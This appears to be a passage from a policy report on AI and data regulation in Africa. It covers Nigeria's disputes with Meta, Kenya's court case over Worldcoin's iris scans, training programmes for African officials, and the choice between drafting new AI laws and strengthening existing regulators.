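Accounts conflict over how much Meta paid. PPC Land, a news site on digital marketing, reported that Meta settled for the full $32.8 million, but it also quotes a clause in which the authority sets aside the orders that were the basis for the payment. According to BusinessDay, the authority says that it reduced the penalty, that Meta paid part of it to the government, and that joint projects replaced the rest. The authority has not disclosed the amount. Premium Times found no such payment in the agreement. Meta may have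 paid something under a separate arrangement, but only the authority or the company could prove it. An association of data privacy lawyers has threatened to sue, arguing that the authority had no power to bargain away the penalty.

In June 2026 Nigeria's data protection authority launched a two-year "Meta-Supported" programme whose aims include strengthening institutional capacity in data protection, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026). Public education about privacy is useful, and some of the money may reach people who would not benefit from a fine paid to the treasury. But the authority now has an interest in preserving the programme, which could affect how it handles future complaints about Meta.

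Private litigants won a stronger legal result than the authority did in its settlement. In September 2026 a Lagos judge held that Meta had profiled six applicants without a lawful basis and sent their data abroad without authorisation. Rijo (2026), in *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*, reports that the judge rejected Meta's argument that its terms of service made the profiling a contractual necessity. The case took 254 days from filing to judgment. The applicants won 0.05% of what they had asked for, and Meta can still appeal. The judge also gave Meta until 20 November to swear that its operations in Nigeria comply with the Act, which is close to what the authority had tried to achieve for everyone.

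### Kenya and the iris scans

Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb to prove that each user is a unique human. In Kenya it rewarded people with tokens worth about $50. The High Court of Kenya's judgment in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the country's data protection authority dealt with the companies behind Worldcoin.

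The authority discovered the scanning in March 2022 and wrote the next month to Tools for Humanity, the American company running the project. The company sent an impact assessment, which Kenyan law requires before risky uses of personal data. The authority found it inadequate because it was unclear about matters including contracts and the validity of people's consent. On 23 June the authority told the company to restrict its data processing for 60 days or until it could show a lawful basis.

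On 14 September the company's lawyers replied by email that it would go ahead anyway. The following day is the date on the certificate registering its German affiliate as a data controller, the legal term for whoever decides how to use personal data. The American company received its own certificate in April 2023, after a missing income statement delayed it. Apparently the staff who processed registrations checked an applicant's paperwork but not whether it was obeying the authority's instructions.

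A second order to stop, in May 2023, had no more effect than the first. The government suspended the project only in August, 13 months after the first instruction and after the project had become a public controversy. The authority cancelled both certificates in September.

Five civil society organisations, led by the Katiba Institute, then took the companies to court. The authority was formally among the parties they sued, but it supported their case with its records. On 5 May 2025 the court found that the companies had breached the Data Protection Act and the constitutional right to privacy. They had started without registering, had no adequate impact assessment, and had obtained consent in exchange for tokens. The judge banned further collection on those terms and gave the companies seven days to destroy the scans under the authority's supervision. She imposed no fine, and each side paid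 its own costs.

The authority later said that the company had erased all the scans from 2023, according to RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans' biometric data after court ruling*. The Katiba Institute, which had no reason to favour Worldcoin, welcomed the deletion and credited the authority with securing full compliance. Kenya therefore got the data deleted, which Nigeria has not managed, although Kenya collected no money.

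### What holds a regulator has over a company abroad

A fine works only if the company has money that the regulator can seize, since foreign courts usually refuse to collect another state's penalties. A local subsidiary may have assets to seize, but companies can choose how much money to keep there. Companies can also dispute their local address. Meta told the Lagos court that it is a Delaware company based in California and that it had never advertised the Lagos office named in the suit.

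Registration takes fewer resources to enforce because the regulator can withdraw a company's registration. Tech-ish (2025) reports that Kenya cancelled Worldcoin's certificates and that Indonesia suspended the project after finding that a local partner had misused outdated registration documents. Uganda's data protection office ordered Google to register within 30 days in July 2025, according to PPC Land. Registration gives the regulator a named contact and an offence that is simple to prove, but it doesn't show that a product is safe.

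Rules are also easier to enforce against a foreign company that has a local agent. Worldcoin's companies argued late in the case that the applicants should have served papers on them abroad, with the court's permission. The judge disagreed, because the companies had agents collecting data in Kenya and Kenyan lawyers who had taken part from the start. A company that sells access to an AI model over the internet may have neither, which is a good reason to require such companies to appoint a local representative before they do business.

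Blocking a service is the harshest measure and also harms its users. Nigeria banned Twitter in June 2021 and later claimed to have reached a deal with the company, but has never published the details. Blocking WhatsApp would cut traders off from their customers. Kenya could stop Worldcoin much more easily because hardly anyone's livelihood depended on it and its operators had to work in public places with a visible device.

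Contracts let a regulator reach a foreign supplier through its local customers. A central bank could forbid lenders from using any AI model whose supplier won't keep records of its versions or answer the regulator's questions. The supplier would then have to accept these terms or lose the customers, and the regulator wouldn't need to sue it. This is probably the best route in the phone lender's case.

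### When a company will comply

A company has three choices when a regulator gives it an order: to comply, to ignore the order, or to leave the country. If *C* is the yearly cost of complying, *F* the penalty, *p* the chance that the regulator actually collects it, and *V* the yearly profit from the country, the company will comply only if

C < p × F and C < V

The first part is the arithmetic of deterrence from the lender's case. The second part matters more for foreign companies, because they can leave.

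Suppose an AI company earns a profit of $1 a year from each user, and a new rule would cost it $3 million a year for audits, testing in local languages and a local representative. In a country with 60 million users, the company would lose $60 million a year by leaving, so it has good reason to stay, and an expected penalty above $3 million a year would make it comply. In a country with one million users, it would lose only $1 million a year by leaving, which is less than the cost of complying. Raising the fine there wouldn't make the company comply, because it would leave if it took the threat seriously and ignore the rule if it didn't.

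Small markets are at a disadvantage because an audit costs a company about the same however many users it has in a country, while its profit depends on that number. A small country can avoid this problem by asking for something the company already does elsewhere. Meta had to change its advertising in Europe after data protection authorities ruled in 2023 that it could not rely on its contracts with users to justify personalised advertising. Letting Nigerians refuse such advertising would therefore take relatively little engineering, though Meta would lose advertising revenue from those who did. A company may still resist a demand that would cost little to meet in one country if it expects many others to copy it.

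Meta's threat to leave Nigeria is hard to judge because the decision depends mainly on what the company earns there. The $220 million penalty is less than half a day of Meta's global advertising income, but it amounts to about $3.70 for each of the 60 million Nigerians in the data protection authority's case. Meta could well earn that back in a few years, and leaving would also open the market to its rivals.

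### Do African rules lack leverage or quality?

Arthur Sidney, an American lawyer, argued in Tech Policy Press in February 2026 that African governments write good rules but lack the power to make companies follow them. He thinks several African frameworks address automated decisions more explicitly than American ones do. In his account, power over companies comes from access to a market, the volume of government purchases, control over infrastructure and data, and the reach of enforcement, including audits and penalties. He recommends that governments share procurement standards, align their basic data rules and bargain with technology companies together.

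The arithmetic above supports him on market size. If ten countries, each with a million users, required the same audit and accepted its results, the company would weigh one $3 million cost against $10 million in profit and would have a reason to stay.

The cases fit his argument less well, because Nigeria has the larger market and imposed larger sums, but Kenya got the clearer result. The size of Nigeria's penalty does not explain the difference either. In April 2025, the month of the tribunal's ruling, the European Commission fined Meta a similar amount, €200 million, under its digital markets law.

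The two Nigerian regulators are an even better comparison, because they faced the same company in the same market over similar conduct. The FCCPC defended its order and won on nearly every point. The data protection authority settled before any court ruled against it. Its spokesperson said it aims "to promote businesses, not to spoil businesses", which suggests that it was partly unwilling to fight. It may also have feared losing, or doubted it could pay for years of appeals. Greater market power would not have removed these reasons, although it might have made a long fight seem more worthwhile.

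The quality of the law matters more than Sidney allows. The advertising council lost its entire penalty because it had used a power the law did not give it. Under Kenya's Act, only people whose data a company holds can complain to the authority, so the civil society organisations had to go to court. The authority told the judge that the Act needs amending to keep up with technology.

Part of the disagreement comes from Sidney's definition of leverage, which includes audit capacity and enforcement, so almost any failure to enforce a rule would confirm his argument. A more useful definition would separate bargaining power, which depends on the market and on how much people need the product, from state capacity. Governments can pool bargaining power by acting together, but each still needs some state capacity, because a company that agrees to a common African standard will break it in countries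 where nobody checks.

### From data cases to AI cases

The Kenyan case was easier to prove than most AI cases will be. The authority told the court that nobody disputed the main facts: the companies had collected the scans, had offered cryptocurrency for them, and had no assessment that the authority considered adequate. Letters, registration records and consent forms were enough evidence, and the judge did not have to decide how any software worked.

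That also allowed the organisations to ask for judicial review, in which a court examines whether conduct was lawful. Citing an earlier ruling, the authority acknowledged that this procedure doesn't suit disputes in which the court must weigh conflicting evidence. If a lender denied discriminating against speakers of a regional language, the court would have to weigh conflicting expert evidence, so the quick procedure that worked against Worldcoin might not be available.

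Someone who sues alone will find it even harder to enforce the rules. In the Delta case, the judge dismissed the claim because the applicant had not given enough evidence that Meta had unlawfully processed her data (Agbo, 2026, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta*). Most of the evidence about what a company does with a person's data is on the company's own computers. The same is true of evidence about an AI model's decision, and the applicant may not even know that a model made it.

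Remedies are also hard to enforce. The court ordered Worldcoin to destroy iris scans, but the order covered only the data. The company had described the first phase of its project as field testing or machine learning, and a model trained on scans keeps some of what it learned after the scans are deleted. Checking that a company has removed the influence of certain data from a model would take specialists whom few regulators employ. Deletion of the scans is also hard to verify. The data was on Amazon's servers in South Africa, according to CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. An official in Nairobi can look at deletion records and ask questions, but has to trust the company about copies.

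Regulators can avoid some of these problems by enforcing duties to keep and produce documents. Kenya's authority did not have to prove that the iris scans had harmed anyone, because failing to produce an adequate assessment was itself an offence under the Act. If the phone lender had a legal duty to keep its records and report its error rates, a lawyer could prove a breach by showing that the records or reports were missing. The authority could then order the lender to stop using the model until it produced them.

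The method fails when a company submits a complete but misleading report. Officials could find the faults in Worldcoin's assessment because most were legal problems, such as a vague contract or a doubtful basis for consent. The same officials would see nothing wrong with a lender's report that gave a low error rate calculated only from people who received loans.

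## Which training and support programmes exist, and do they work?

UN agencies, aid donors, universities and technology companies offer African officials many programmes. Most teach skills that an official with no technical background can learn in an afternoon, such as asking which borrowers a lender's error rate covers. Designing a lending trial that would give a better estimate of that rate takes someone with years of practice.

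### What governments asked for

In 2020 UNESCO asked governments across Africa what they needed to deal with AI. *Artificial Intelligence Needs Assessment Survey in Africa* (Sibal and Neupane, 2021) reports the answers from 32 countries. Most wanted training for all three branches of government, and few had started any.

| Who would be trained | Countries that asked for training | Countries that had already acted |
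|---|---|---|
| Government officials | 25 | 5 |
| Members of parliament and their staff | 29 | 1 |
| Judges and court officials | 29 | 2 |

The survey closed more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so the last column is out of date. Some answers were doubtful even then. Equatorial Guinea was the only country that reported helping its parliament, and its ministry for culture, tourism and arts promotion filled in the form. A university answered for Rwanda. Governments could also ask UNESCO for training without committing to anything.

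The governments' self-ratings are even less reliable. Twenty-six governments, including Egypt, Ghana and Nigeria, reported a significant shortage of people who could deal with the ethics of AI. The six that reported no shortage included Sudan and Madagascar, which both score zero on policy capacity in the 2025 Oxford index. Officials who already work on AI probably notice gaps that others miss, so such surveys may understate the need where it is greatest.

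Training would meet only part of the need. When UNESCO asked governments about developing standards for AI products, 26 said they lacked the staff and 29 said they lacked the money.

UNESCO has published a list of skills that civil servants need, which its *Torchbearers of Digital Governance in Africa* summarises under the headings of planning, data, and management. The list includes drafting legal frameworks and assessing the ethical impact of AI systems. Most of the other skills would help a government digitise its own services, and few concern inspecting private companies.

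### Short courses

Qhala, an organisation in Nairobi, ran masterclasses for policymakers in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa between late 2025 and early 2026, according to its *Ethical AI Governance for African Policymakers*. Each masterclass had 30 to 60 participants from ministries, regulators and legislatures. The organisers wanted 40 percent of participants to be women (Wamicha 2026, *Inclusive AI Governance*).

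Mucha's *Implementing AI Literacy Programs for Policymakers* reports that many participants could not at first tell AI from ordinary automation. An official who thinks of the phone lender's model as another computer program won't ask for the instructions it received or the version that made the decision. Case studies and simulated policy decisions worked better than lectures, and technical vocabulary made people lose interest.

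Other short courses bring together people from many countries. In May 2026, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, held an EU-funded four-day course in Nairobi for 30 people from 20 countries, according to the Joint SDG Fund's *Global Training in Kenya Strengthens Public Sector Leadership for AI* (2026). UNDP's *Strengthening Judicial Capacity on the Ethical and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a three-day course in Bangkok for 27 judges from 13 countries. *AI, Data Protection and the Rule of Law*, from Rwanda's Ministry of Justice, reports a course for 31 judges, prosecutors and other legal professionals.

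Online courses reach far more people. Kenya aims to train 20,000 officials by 2027 through a course by UNESCO and the University of Oxford. UNESCO runs the course with the Kenya School of Government, the state's training college. The Joint SDG Fund, a UN fund that supports the programme, reports this target but not how many officials have completed the course. The largest programme is the free Government AI Campus. Its operator, Apolitical (2026), says it has trained 500,000 public servants in 163 countries, with support from Google's charitable arm and the Rockefeller Foundation. Apolitical and Qhala have also opened an academy for African policymakers, with a first intake of 500 from six countries, according to The Star's *Q Academy to train public servants in AI as it launches* (2025).

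UNESCO (2026) reports that its Global Judges Initiative has trained more than 38,000 judges and other court professionals, and presents this as preparation for governing AI. But the initiative began in 2014 with courses on free expression, access to information and the safety of journalists, and Sibal and Neupane counted 17,000 people trained in those subjects. If the new total includes them, at most about 21,000 people have studied AI. By 2022 about 4,400 had registered for UNESCO's course on AI and the rule of law, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Why Digital Transformation and AI Matter for Justice* (2022).

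### Peer networks and workshops

The Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network grew out of an online course that Germany's GIZ organised in late 2021. According to *The AI Policy Playbook* (Anthony, Govender and colleagues, 2024), about 20 officials founded it in Cape Town in March 2022. They came from Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa, Uganda and the Indian state of Telangana, and Indonesia joined in 2024. Members meet online and in person, compare drafts and prepare common positions for international meetings. The Global Center on AI Governance has run the network's secretariat since 2025.

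A network suits officials who may be the only ones in their ministry working on AI. It also costs little, and any government can reuse the course materials for free. But its members share experience of drafting AI policies, and as of June 2024 none of their countries had begun to implement one. Members can comment on the aims of each other's policies but can't check the references, and South Africa had to withdraw its draft over fictitious references after four years in the network.

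Intergovernmental workshops are shorter versions of the same idea. The OECD, France's development agency and Britain's foreign ministry brought senior officials from 12 African countries to Nairobi for two days in March 2026, with sessions on farming, language models and regulation. The OECD will use the results in policy guidance it is writing. Its recommendations include a defined set of AI skills for regulators, which later courses could use as a standard for testing, and regular exchanges between African policymakers.

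### University certificates and fellowships

University courses last longer and attract a wider mix of people. In 2024 the Global Center on AI Governance started two with South African universities. The University of Cape Town's course on AI ethics and policy lasted 12 weeks and had 20 participants. The University of Pretoria's course on AI and human rights held 17 seminars in one week for 50 people, including data protection commissioners, from 20 African countries, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

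The Cape Town course ran twice in 2025, for five weeks each time, and had more applicants than places. The center also planned a free online course for 200 people and admitted more than 1,000. These courses teach law, ethics and policy, which helps a ministry write rules. A newer project at the University of Cape Town, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, is meant to include hands-on training and technical work on whether AI systems are reliable, which may be closer to what an evaluator needs.

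Fellowships pay people to do a piece of work. Code for Africa's *AI Ethics Fellowship* offered two places to mid-career professionals, who would write recommendations on how governments should adopt AI. A UN fellowship for African civil servants isn't about AI, but its design is more useful. Fellows work in a UN body, then spend two months at home preparing to carry out their project in their own institution, with help from the local UN office (United Nations, *Fellowship Structure, Phase Details & Post-Fellowship Follow-up*).

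### Placing specialists inside institutions

Placement programmes put specialists in the institutions that need them. The African Union has hosted young digital specialists through such placements since 2021. enpact's *Empowering African youth to drive digital innovation across Africa* describes the third group, 12 fellows placed for 12 months from April 2026 with German funding. Each receives €2,500 a month, up to €800 for equipment and €500 for learning. The total is up to €31,300 per person, or about €376,000 for the group, before travel, training camps and administration.

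Four of the 12 are software developers, and most of the others analyse data or improve internal systems such as human resources. None works on AI oversight, but the same design could serve a regulator. One engineer who spent a year inside a central bank could run the paired-language test on several lenders, write down the method and show two permanent staff how to repeat it. But the engineer might do all the work alone, leaving the bank unable to repeat the test after the year ends.

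### People trained and work done

Most organisers report how many people they trained rather than changes in what governments do, such as catching a faulty report or getting a company to obey a rule.

| Programme | What its organisers report | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI Campus | 500,000 people trained; 75 percent more confident in using AI tools | Officials who find errors in an AI system's output |
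| Qhala masterclasses | Participants' feedback and facilitators' observations | Participants who later ask a company for its records |
| Africa-Asia network | Meetings, a playbook and joint positions | Rules that members share and enforce |
| African Union fellowship | 12 placements | Systems still in use after the fellows leave |
| Telangana workshop | Guidelines for buying AI | Suppliers that meet the guidelines |

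Telangana's two-day workshop came closest to an outcome. The state government brought together officials from several departments to discuss AI's risks and possible rules for it. That discussion led to the idea of guidelines on buying AI, and the government posted the final draft online for a month of public comment. Anthony and colleagues also describe a week-long course in Rwanda for officials from ministries such as health and agriculture, and expect its main benefits to come when those ministries carry out the AI policy. Telangana's workshop probably achieved more because its participants had a specific document to produce, though a state that holds such a workshop may have been ready to write guidelines anyway.

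The reported gains in confidence are weak evidence that the training works. An official can become more confident in using a chatbot without learning how it fails, and may then trust it too much. Mucha concludes that good training significantly improves policymakers' understanding, but the evidence comes from the sessions themselves, with no comparison group and no test of participants months later.

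A proper test would be cheap. Kenya could invite officials in random order and give both the early and the late groups a mock report from a lender, with a low error rate that covers only people who received loans. Suppose 20 percent of untrained officials spot the flaw and the course raises this to 30 percent. The formula used earlier for loan decisions gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290

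Two groups of 290 would total 580 officials, less than 3 percent of Kenya's target. The organisers would have to count everyone they invited, including those who dropped out, because people who finish an online course are keener than those who don't. The Cape Town course has more applicants than places, so it could also assign places by lottery, though it would need several rounds to reach a useful number of people. A second check a year later would show how many trained officials still worked for the government and whether their offices had examined any AI system.

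### Lessons from tax and medicines

Governments received technical help in other fields long before AI, and some of it produced results that are easier to count. Tax Inspectors Without Borders, a joint programme of the OECD and the UN Development Programme, sends experienced auditors to work beside a country's tax officials on real audits of multinational companies. Its organisers credit it with more than $2 billion in extra tax revenue. Governments might have collected some of that money without the visiting auditors, but the figure is at least a partial measure of the programme's work.

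Medicines regulators have learned in a similar way. The World Health Organization, which checks the quality of medicines that aid agencies buy, has brought in assessors from African regulators to review manufacturers' files alongside experienced colleagues. The British think tank ODI has long sent young economists, and later statisticians, to work for two years as civil servants in posts that host governments request and partly fund. These fellows fill gaps quickly, but a ministry can come to rely on a new one every two years and never train a successor.

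In all three designs, people learn on real cases for longer than a workshop lasts, and the host institution has a use for the result. *Building State Capability*, which describes isomorphic mimicry, recommends much the same approach: local officials choose a problem, try a solution and adapt it. For AI, this would mean sending an experienced evaluator to a central bank that is handling a complaint about a lender. The evaluator could return for each stage of the case, and the bank's staff would do the work in between.

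The comparison with tax is limited because tax audits bring in money, which gives a finance ministry a reason to keep paying the auditors. An AI evaluator who stops a lender from refusing creditworthy traders brings in little or nothing for the treasury, so the ministry may cut the post at the next budget.

### When trained staff leave

Training makes officials more valuable to other employers. The OECD notes that African countries' shortages of technical and regulatory skills worsen when people move abroad or to other employers, though it gives no figures. If a regulator trained 12 people and lost a quarter of those remaining each year, about five would be left after three years. To keep 12, the regulator would have to train three new people every year, which a one-off donor project doesn't provide.

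Training is not always wasted when an official leaves. A former regulator who becomes a lender's compliance officer may make the lender more careful, although she also knows which reports her old colleagues don't check. If she emigrates, her country usually loses this benefit too. Some governments make officials repay the cost of training if they leave within a few years, but this does little to keep an engineer who can earn several times as much at a foreign company.

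Regulators can make it easier to keep what their staff have learned after they leave. A written test kit such as SafeAlert, the Nigerian set of fraud messages, remains usable after its makers leave if someone keeps it updated. Training teams of three or four people from the same office also reduces the risk of losing all the knowledge at once. Creating suitable posts matters as much as running courses. Rwanda created a chief digital officer post in each ministry before it drafted its AI policy. Anthony and colleagues suggest that governments include AI duties in such jobs and assess staff on them, so that the duties pass to the next person in the post.

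### When aid shrinks

Foreign aid pays for much of this training. Germany supports the policymaker network and the African Union's fellowship, the EU paid for the four-day course in Nairobi, and Canada and Britain fund the Global Center on AI Governance's main projects, including the new safety hub. USAID has closed, and Britain is cutting its aid budget to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027. The OECD lists falling aid among the obstacles to carrying out African AI strategies.

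Cuts may also push donors towards the wrong programmes. A placement costs more than €31,000 a year for one person, while an online course costs very little per person and lets a donor list many trainees in its annual report. A donor with less money will find the course easier to defend, even if the placement does more for a regulator.

Companies can fill some of the gap. In October 2024 Google's charitable arm pledged $5.8 million for AI and cybersecurity training in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa (Sehloho, 2024, *Google to invest $5.8M in African AI training*). That money was not only for officials, but the Global Center on AI Governance also lists Google as its partner in a project that combined capacity building for African data protection authorities with writing a white paper on cloud policy. These authorities regulate Google. A company-funded course can still be good, but its organisers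 have little reason to include an exercise on investigating the company that funds it.

Governments can take over the cheaper parts of these programmes. Mucha recommends moving AI training into existing civil service colleges, at moderate cost, and Kenya has taken a step in that direction by using its own school of government. Specialists are harder to pay for, but a regulator can charge the firms it licenses. A central bank that collected €320 a year from each of 100 lenders would raise €32,000 a year, enough to pay one engineer at the African Union fellowship's rate.

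## Should governments write new AI laws or enforce the ones they have?

A regulator can examine a lender's AI system only if a law entitles it to the lender's records. Many African countries already have a data protection or consumer law that probably grants this access. Several governments are drafting AI laws anyway, though none of the best-known drafts, in Kenya, Ethiopia, Morocco and Nigeria, appears to be in force yet.

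### The drafts and where they stand

Kenya's draft is the most detailed. Senator Karen Nyamu published her Artificial Intelligence Bill in February 2026. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) describes a new AI Commissioner who would sort systems into four risk classes and ban those in the top class, which pose "severe threats". Companies would have to assess a high-risk system's dangers and its effects on human rights before using it, and keep its datasets and documentation. The Commissioner could inspect premises and systems, demand information and impose fines. An advisory committee would include the data protection authority and civil society.

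The most serious offences carry a fine of up to 5 million shillings (under $40,000) and up to two years in prison. The lender that saves $200,000 a year by skipping tests would still gain even if a court fined it every year. Prison is the stronger threat, because directors who knew of an offence and failed to act would also be guilty. It would worry the founder of a Nairobi start-up far more than an executive in California.

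The ICT committee of Kenya's Senate rejected the AI bill in October because it found the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young sector, according to *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026). *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 4 December that the committee had advised the Senate not to proceed with the bill and to wait for a national policy before legislating on AI. The full Senate could still disagree. It had not held the bill's second reading by August, according to Mzalendo's bill tracker, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026).

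Ethiopia's draft AI law, which shares the EU's risk categories and bans, has apparently not been enacted. In July, the University of Oxford's *Ethiopia's Emerging AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) still described the country's AI rules as policy-level, with the state AI institute as coordinator. In September, the Council of Ministers approved measures on federal institutions, data governance, electricity, tax and defence, but the summary in allAfrica's *Council of Ministers Refers Key Bills to HPR* (2026) does not mention an AI law.

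Nigeria has included AI in a wider bill on the digital economy and e-government. TechTrends' *Nigeria steps into AI regulation* lists the bill's main tools: annual impact assessments for high-risk systems, a power to suspend systems that don't comply, and fines capped at ₦10 million (about $7,000) or 2 percent of a company's Nigerian revenue. In June, Yilma and Mutung'u still counted Nigeria in allAfrica among the countries considering a law. The cap is surprisingly low. The competition and consumer commission fined Meta $220 million under existing law, and a 2 percent fine would match that only if Meta earned $11 billion a year in Nigeria.

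Morocco plans a single law for AI, data and digital identity. Yilma and Mutung'u describe it as an idea under consideration, while Oloyede and Adaramola, in *Review of Angola's Proposed Law on Artificial Intelligence*, call it a specific legislative proposal. Its bans and choice of regulator could therefore still change. Oloyede and Adaramola also report proposals in Egypt and Ghana, in addition to Angola's.

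In November, the communications committee of South Africa's Parliament was considering a proposal for a separate AI Act, although it also thought the existing regulators were enough. The two need not conflict, because an act could give those regulators new duties. The national policy would normally settle whether to pass an act, but it is still being redrafted.

### How far existing law reaches

Data protection law can apply to decisions made by AI. Ethiopia's 2024 act gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the right to have a human intervene. Nigeria's act has a similar rule. The trader whom the phone lender refused could invoke these rights without proving that the model was biased.

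The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a lender could pay an employee to click "confirm" on each of the model's refusals and argue that a human had decided. The Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a digital rights organisation, wants Kenya to require a reviewer with real authority to overturn the outcome, as Kambua explains in *CIPESA Weighs in on Kenya's Draft Guidance Notes on AI*.

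The guidance notes that CIPESA commented on show how a regulator can apply an existing law to AI. Kenya's data protection authority drafted the notes, one on AI and one on emerging technologies, to explain how companies can comply with the 2019 Data Protection Act. Under the AI note, a company must register with the authority before it deploys an AI system that processes personal data. Before sending personal data to another country, it must also check that the country protects data adequately. Both rules would apply to the phone lender because it sends every application to a model abroad.

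A regulator can issue a guidance note without a vote in Parliament and revise it when the technology changes. But guidance can only explain a statute, not add offences or powers to it. Some of CIPESA's requests, such as regular audits of the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, may therefore need legislation.

Other regulators have useful rules too. *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* compares policy and law in twelve African countries and finds several practices that could help with AI oversight, including the procedures banks use to manage their models. A central bank that already asks a bank to document and check its credit models could ask it to do the same for a language model. The paper does not settle whether these procedures would cover a phone lender, which depends on whether the lender's country licenses it as a bank.

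### Harms that data protection law misses

The main argument for a dedicated law is that AI can cause harm without misusing anyone's data. An AI adviser that tells a whole district to plant maize three weeks too early may process no personal information, yet the farmers lose their harvest. A hospital may handle its records lawfully while its diagnostic tool misses tuberculosis. Consumer or medical rules might cover such cases, but a farmer using a free service may not count as a consumer because they bought nothing, and a medicines regulator may not treat software as a medical product.

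Kambua identifies several more gaps in the Kenyan AI note. The note prohibits real-time biometric surveillance without legal authority but does not restrict later analysis of stored faces or irises. Its table of high-risk systems leaves out AI in elections, although Kenya votes in 2027. The note also gives no rights to the Kenyan workers who label data and moderate content to train AI models. The authority could close some of these gaps by editing the note.

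Nyamu's bill would go further in a few places. It would make it a crime to distribute AI-generated content that uses a person's image or voice without consent and is likely to cause harm, and it would require companies to assess how a system affects jobs. But in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027*, a legal briefing from the University of Nairobi, Latif (2026) suggests that the bill deals with harm to individuals and overlooks harm to Kenya as a whole. Dependence on a few foreign suppliers is a harm to the whole country, and no trader or patient could bring a complaint about it.

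The other main benefit of a new law is a named regulator. A Kenyan with an AI complaint today may have to choose between the data protection authority, a consumer body and a court. Paul Kimumwe, Kambua's colleague at CIPESA, argues that countries need AI-specific laws with clear mandates and guaranteed resources. Yet he found no dedicated money for Kenya's AI strategy in the 2026/27 budget, a year after its adoption. Nyamu's proposed Commissioner would depend on the same Parliament for funds, or on grants and donations. The President could also remove the Commissioner on a minister's recommendation, so a minister whose department uses a faulty system would have some power over the official inspecting it.

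### Does the European model fit?

Yilma and Mutung'u agree that Africa needs AI legislation, but they want lawmakers to find out first how companies and governments use AI, who controls the data, and who bears the harm. Many countries have data protection laws but no working authority, or an authority without money. Yilma and Mutung'u expect AI laws passed in these conditions to be as aspirational as the strategies that preceded them. They also argue that rules written for well-resourced regulators and consumers who know their rights will not suit places with "thin institutional capacity, informal data flows".

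Effoduh (2026), in *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, criticizes a related problem he calls "normative mimicry", in which governments translate foreign models into African law with little adaptation to local legal traditions. He is concerned with whose ideas the law contains, whereas isomorphic mimicry is about whether the institution works.

A law that draws on Europe's can still work. Kenya's data protection act belongs to a generation of African laws that did so, and Kenya used it to get Worldcoin's iris scans deleted. The country's data protection authority had staff who wrote letters, kept records and could explain them to a judge. Yilma and Mutung'u say only that foreign drafting is "perhaps" why many data protection rules go unapplied. A shortage of money and independence explains at least as much of the problem.

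The EU AI Act is a harder template to follow than the EU's data law because a regulator has to judge how systems behave. Kenya's bill also simplifies the template in a way that adds work. The EU's high-risk list names particular uses, such as credit scoring, while a digest of the Kenyan bill describes high-risk systems as those used in whole sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture and finance. Read literally, that description would include a clinic's appointment reminders and a student's app for identifying crop pests. Nyongesa (2026) worries about such students in *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*. Later regulations could narrow the category, but until then a cautious developer in one of these sectors would have to assume that their system is high-risk.

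The European system also has not yet run at full scale. Its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start only in December 2027, so a government that copies them now is adopting rules whose cost nobody has measured. Vellum's *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* points instead to the United Kingdom, which has no AI act and asks existing regulators to apply common principles. That approach needs fewer new offices, but it relies on regulators that already have specialists.

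### Strengthening existing regulators first

Musoni argued in *Looking into the crystal ball* (ECDPM, 2023) that African governments should postpone AI laws and start with data protection, passing laws where they were missing and giving data protection authorities independence and penalties large enough to matter to foreign companies. Members of the network of African data protection authorities could then write shared model rules for technologies such as facial recognition.

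Eighteen African countries had no data protection law at the time. Kimumwe now counts 40 that have one, leaving about 15 of the African Union's 55 members without. So the first part of Musoni's plan is going fairly well, and most countries still need to fund their data protection authorities. The EU followed the same order. Its data protection authorities had enforced a common law for six years before it adopted the AI Act.

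The OECD similarly recommends that policymakers check consumer, data protection and sector laws for provisions that apply to AI before they draft anything new. Where regulatory capacity is limited, it thinks better enforcement may achieve more than new institutions. Unlike Yilma and Mutung'u, it regards risk-based rules as a pragmatic choice for African governments. This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a central bank can put heavier duties on loan decisions than on chatbots without adopting the whole EU AI Act.

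The OECD notes that existing regulators have limited technical capacity to assess AI risks, so extending their mandates to cover AI is not enough. If a data protection authority already has a backlog of complaints, adding AI to its duties will not help clear it.

### Three smaller options

A full AI law is a useful benchmark for comparing the staff each option needs. Kenya's Commissioner would have to review the risk assessments of public-sector AI systems. If the 47 counties and 50 national bodies each used two high-risk systems, and each review took a specialist two weeks, the 194 reviews would take 388 weeks of work, or about nine people working full-time for a year. The Commissioner would also have to audit private companies, investigate complaints, run sandboxes and teach the public about AI in every county. Forty staff would be a modest estimate for all this work.

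Existing regulators could write AI rules for only two or three sectors, such as lending, health and public services. If a central bank tested 100 lenders every two years, and each test took three weeks, it would need 150 weeks of work a year, or about three people. Three sectors would need about ten people. Each regulator could use powers it already has, such as withdrawing a licence. The rules would not cover hiring, schools, social media feeds or deepfakes, and a supplier whose model serves all three sectors might face the same questions from three regulators.

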